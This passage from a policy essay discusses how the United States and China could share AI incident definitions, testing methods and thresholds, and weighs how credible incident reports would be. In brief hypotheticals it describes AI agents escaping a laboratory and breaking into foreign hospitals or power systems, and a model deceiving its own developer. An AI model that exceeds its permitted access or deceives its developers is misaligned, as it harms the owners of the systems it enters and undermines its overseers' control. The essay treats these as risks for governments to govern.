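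The two governments therefore agree on some outcomes they want to avoid, but not on what either should give up to avoid them. In the laboratory game that Caparrós and Finus discuss, the players wanted the same outcome and still failed to reach it, because each feared being the only one to act carefully. The governments' current agreement is enough for measures that would leave a government little worse off even if the other side cheated.

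### A minimum that needs no trust

According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. A shared vocabulary for incidents, common test methods and agreed thresholds would all qualify. Each government would apply them to its own developers, and neither would have to accept the other's certificates, inspectors or courts.

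The vocabulary could begin with an event both sides can recognise, an AI agent operating without permission on a computer in the other country. Officials would not have to judge intent or, as the American state laws require in cases of deception, estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A notice would need only a few facts, such as when the agent got in, which systems it reached, whether it is still running, and how to recognise its traffic. If an agent from a San Francisco laboratory entered a Shanghai hospital, the hospital could use the description of its traffic to look for the agent on other machines.

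GCSP proposes a longer list of incidents, including stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits. Some of these would be hard to use between rivals. If a developer's weights were stolen, American officials might suspect China and would then be unlikely to tell it about the theft. "Behaviour outside intended limits" could describe almost any bug. Both governments would probably do better to start with the narrow definition and add to it later.

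Test methods are more sensitive, but governments can share a method without sharing the test questions. The two sides could agree on how many times to run each test, how hard testers should try to get past a model's refusals, and how to report uncertainty. Each would then write its own dangerous questions and test its own developers' models. Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. In 1962 an American official publicly described the coded locks the United States was adding to its warheads, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. Each side could benefit from locks on the other's weapons without inspecting them.

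The United States and China could share testing methods without sharing results. A Chinese official who learns that a Chinese model helps people make pathogens has good reason to stop its release, whatever the United States does. Each government would use the methods for its own safety, so one that cheated would mostly harm itself. This argument is weaker for hacking ability, which a government may want in its own models.

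The two countries could also check their testing methods on a model both can download. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, and in 2025 the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated several of DeepSeek's on its own servers. Chinese institutes could run the same method on the same models and compare the results, as Singapore and South Korea did with their office tasks. A large gap would show that one side's testers were missing something. The exercise would reveal little about the best American models, whose developers keep the weights secret, or about unreleased models from either country.

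Thresholds range from easy to very hard to set. An alert threshold, such as any unauthorised access to a hospital, a power grid or a government system, needs only a list of such incidents. A computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also easy to write down, and since each government would use it only to choose which of its own models to test, a false count would again mostly harm the country that made it. But Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, which gives them more reason to get strong results from less computing. A fixed number would therefore probably cover more American models than equally capable Chinese ones, and American negotiators might resist it. A threshold based on capability would treat both sides more evenly, but the two governments would have to agree on the test first.

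### What a false report would cost

A government could misuse an incident channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose that American investigators trace a break-in at a power company to servers in China. Before hearing anything from Beijing, they think there is a 10% chance that an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and a 90% chance that somebody attacked on purpose. A message then arrives on the channel to say that it was an accident. Suppose also that China would send this message after 80% of real accidents, and call the share of deliberate attacks after which it would send the same message q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the break-in really was an accident is now:

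(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × q)

| How often China would use the message to hide an attack (q) | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the channel's value depends almost entirely on how rarely the sender lies. The Americans may leave an attacker inside the power company's systems for days if they believe a false message, or retaliate for an accident if they disbelieve a true one.

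A discovered lie would also hurt the government that told it. If American officials had put q at 5% and then caught China in a lie, they might raise it to 50%. After the next genuine accident, the same message would raise their estimate that it was an accident to only 15%, instead of 64%, and China would have lost its best means of preventing retaliation. This gives both governments a reason to be honest about small incidents, but it is a weaker restraint on a government planning one large attack, which may not care what happens to the channel afterwards.

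A message saying that an AI agent broke into a system by accident is more believable if it reveals things an attacker would want to hide. A notice that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is good evidence of an accident, since an undetected attacker gains little by confessing. So is a list of the other machines the agent entered, because an attacker who shared it would lose access to them. A promise to stop the agent at a stated time is much weaker evidence, since an attacker could also stop on schedule. The two countries could build requests for early notice and lists of affected machines into a shared vocabulary from the start.

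A government could also invent a danger to slow its rival down, for example by claiming that its tests had found a serious flaw in a training technique both countries use. A false alarm is easier to expose if the notice has to describe the test, because the other side can run it on its own models within days. Both countries gain if the flaw is real, but a false report wastes some of the rival's time and badly damages the sender's credibility.

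A government may be more likely to conceal an AI incident than to report it falsely. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. AI agents that break into foreign systems also leave traces, which security companies and victims in other countries can compare, so a government that hides such an incident runs a real risk of exposure. But a model that deceives its developer inside a laboratory, or helps one of the developer's employees with a weapon, leaves no evidence abroad. The other government would have to learn of it from its spies, and might be unable to raise it without revealing how it knew.
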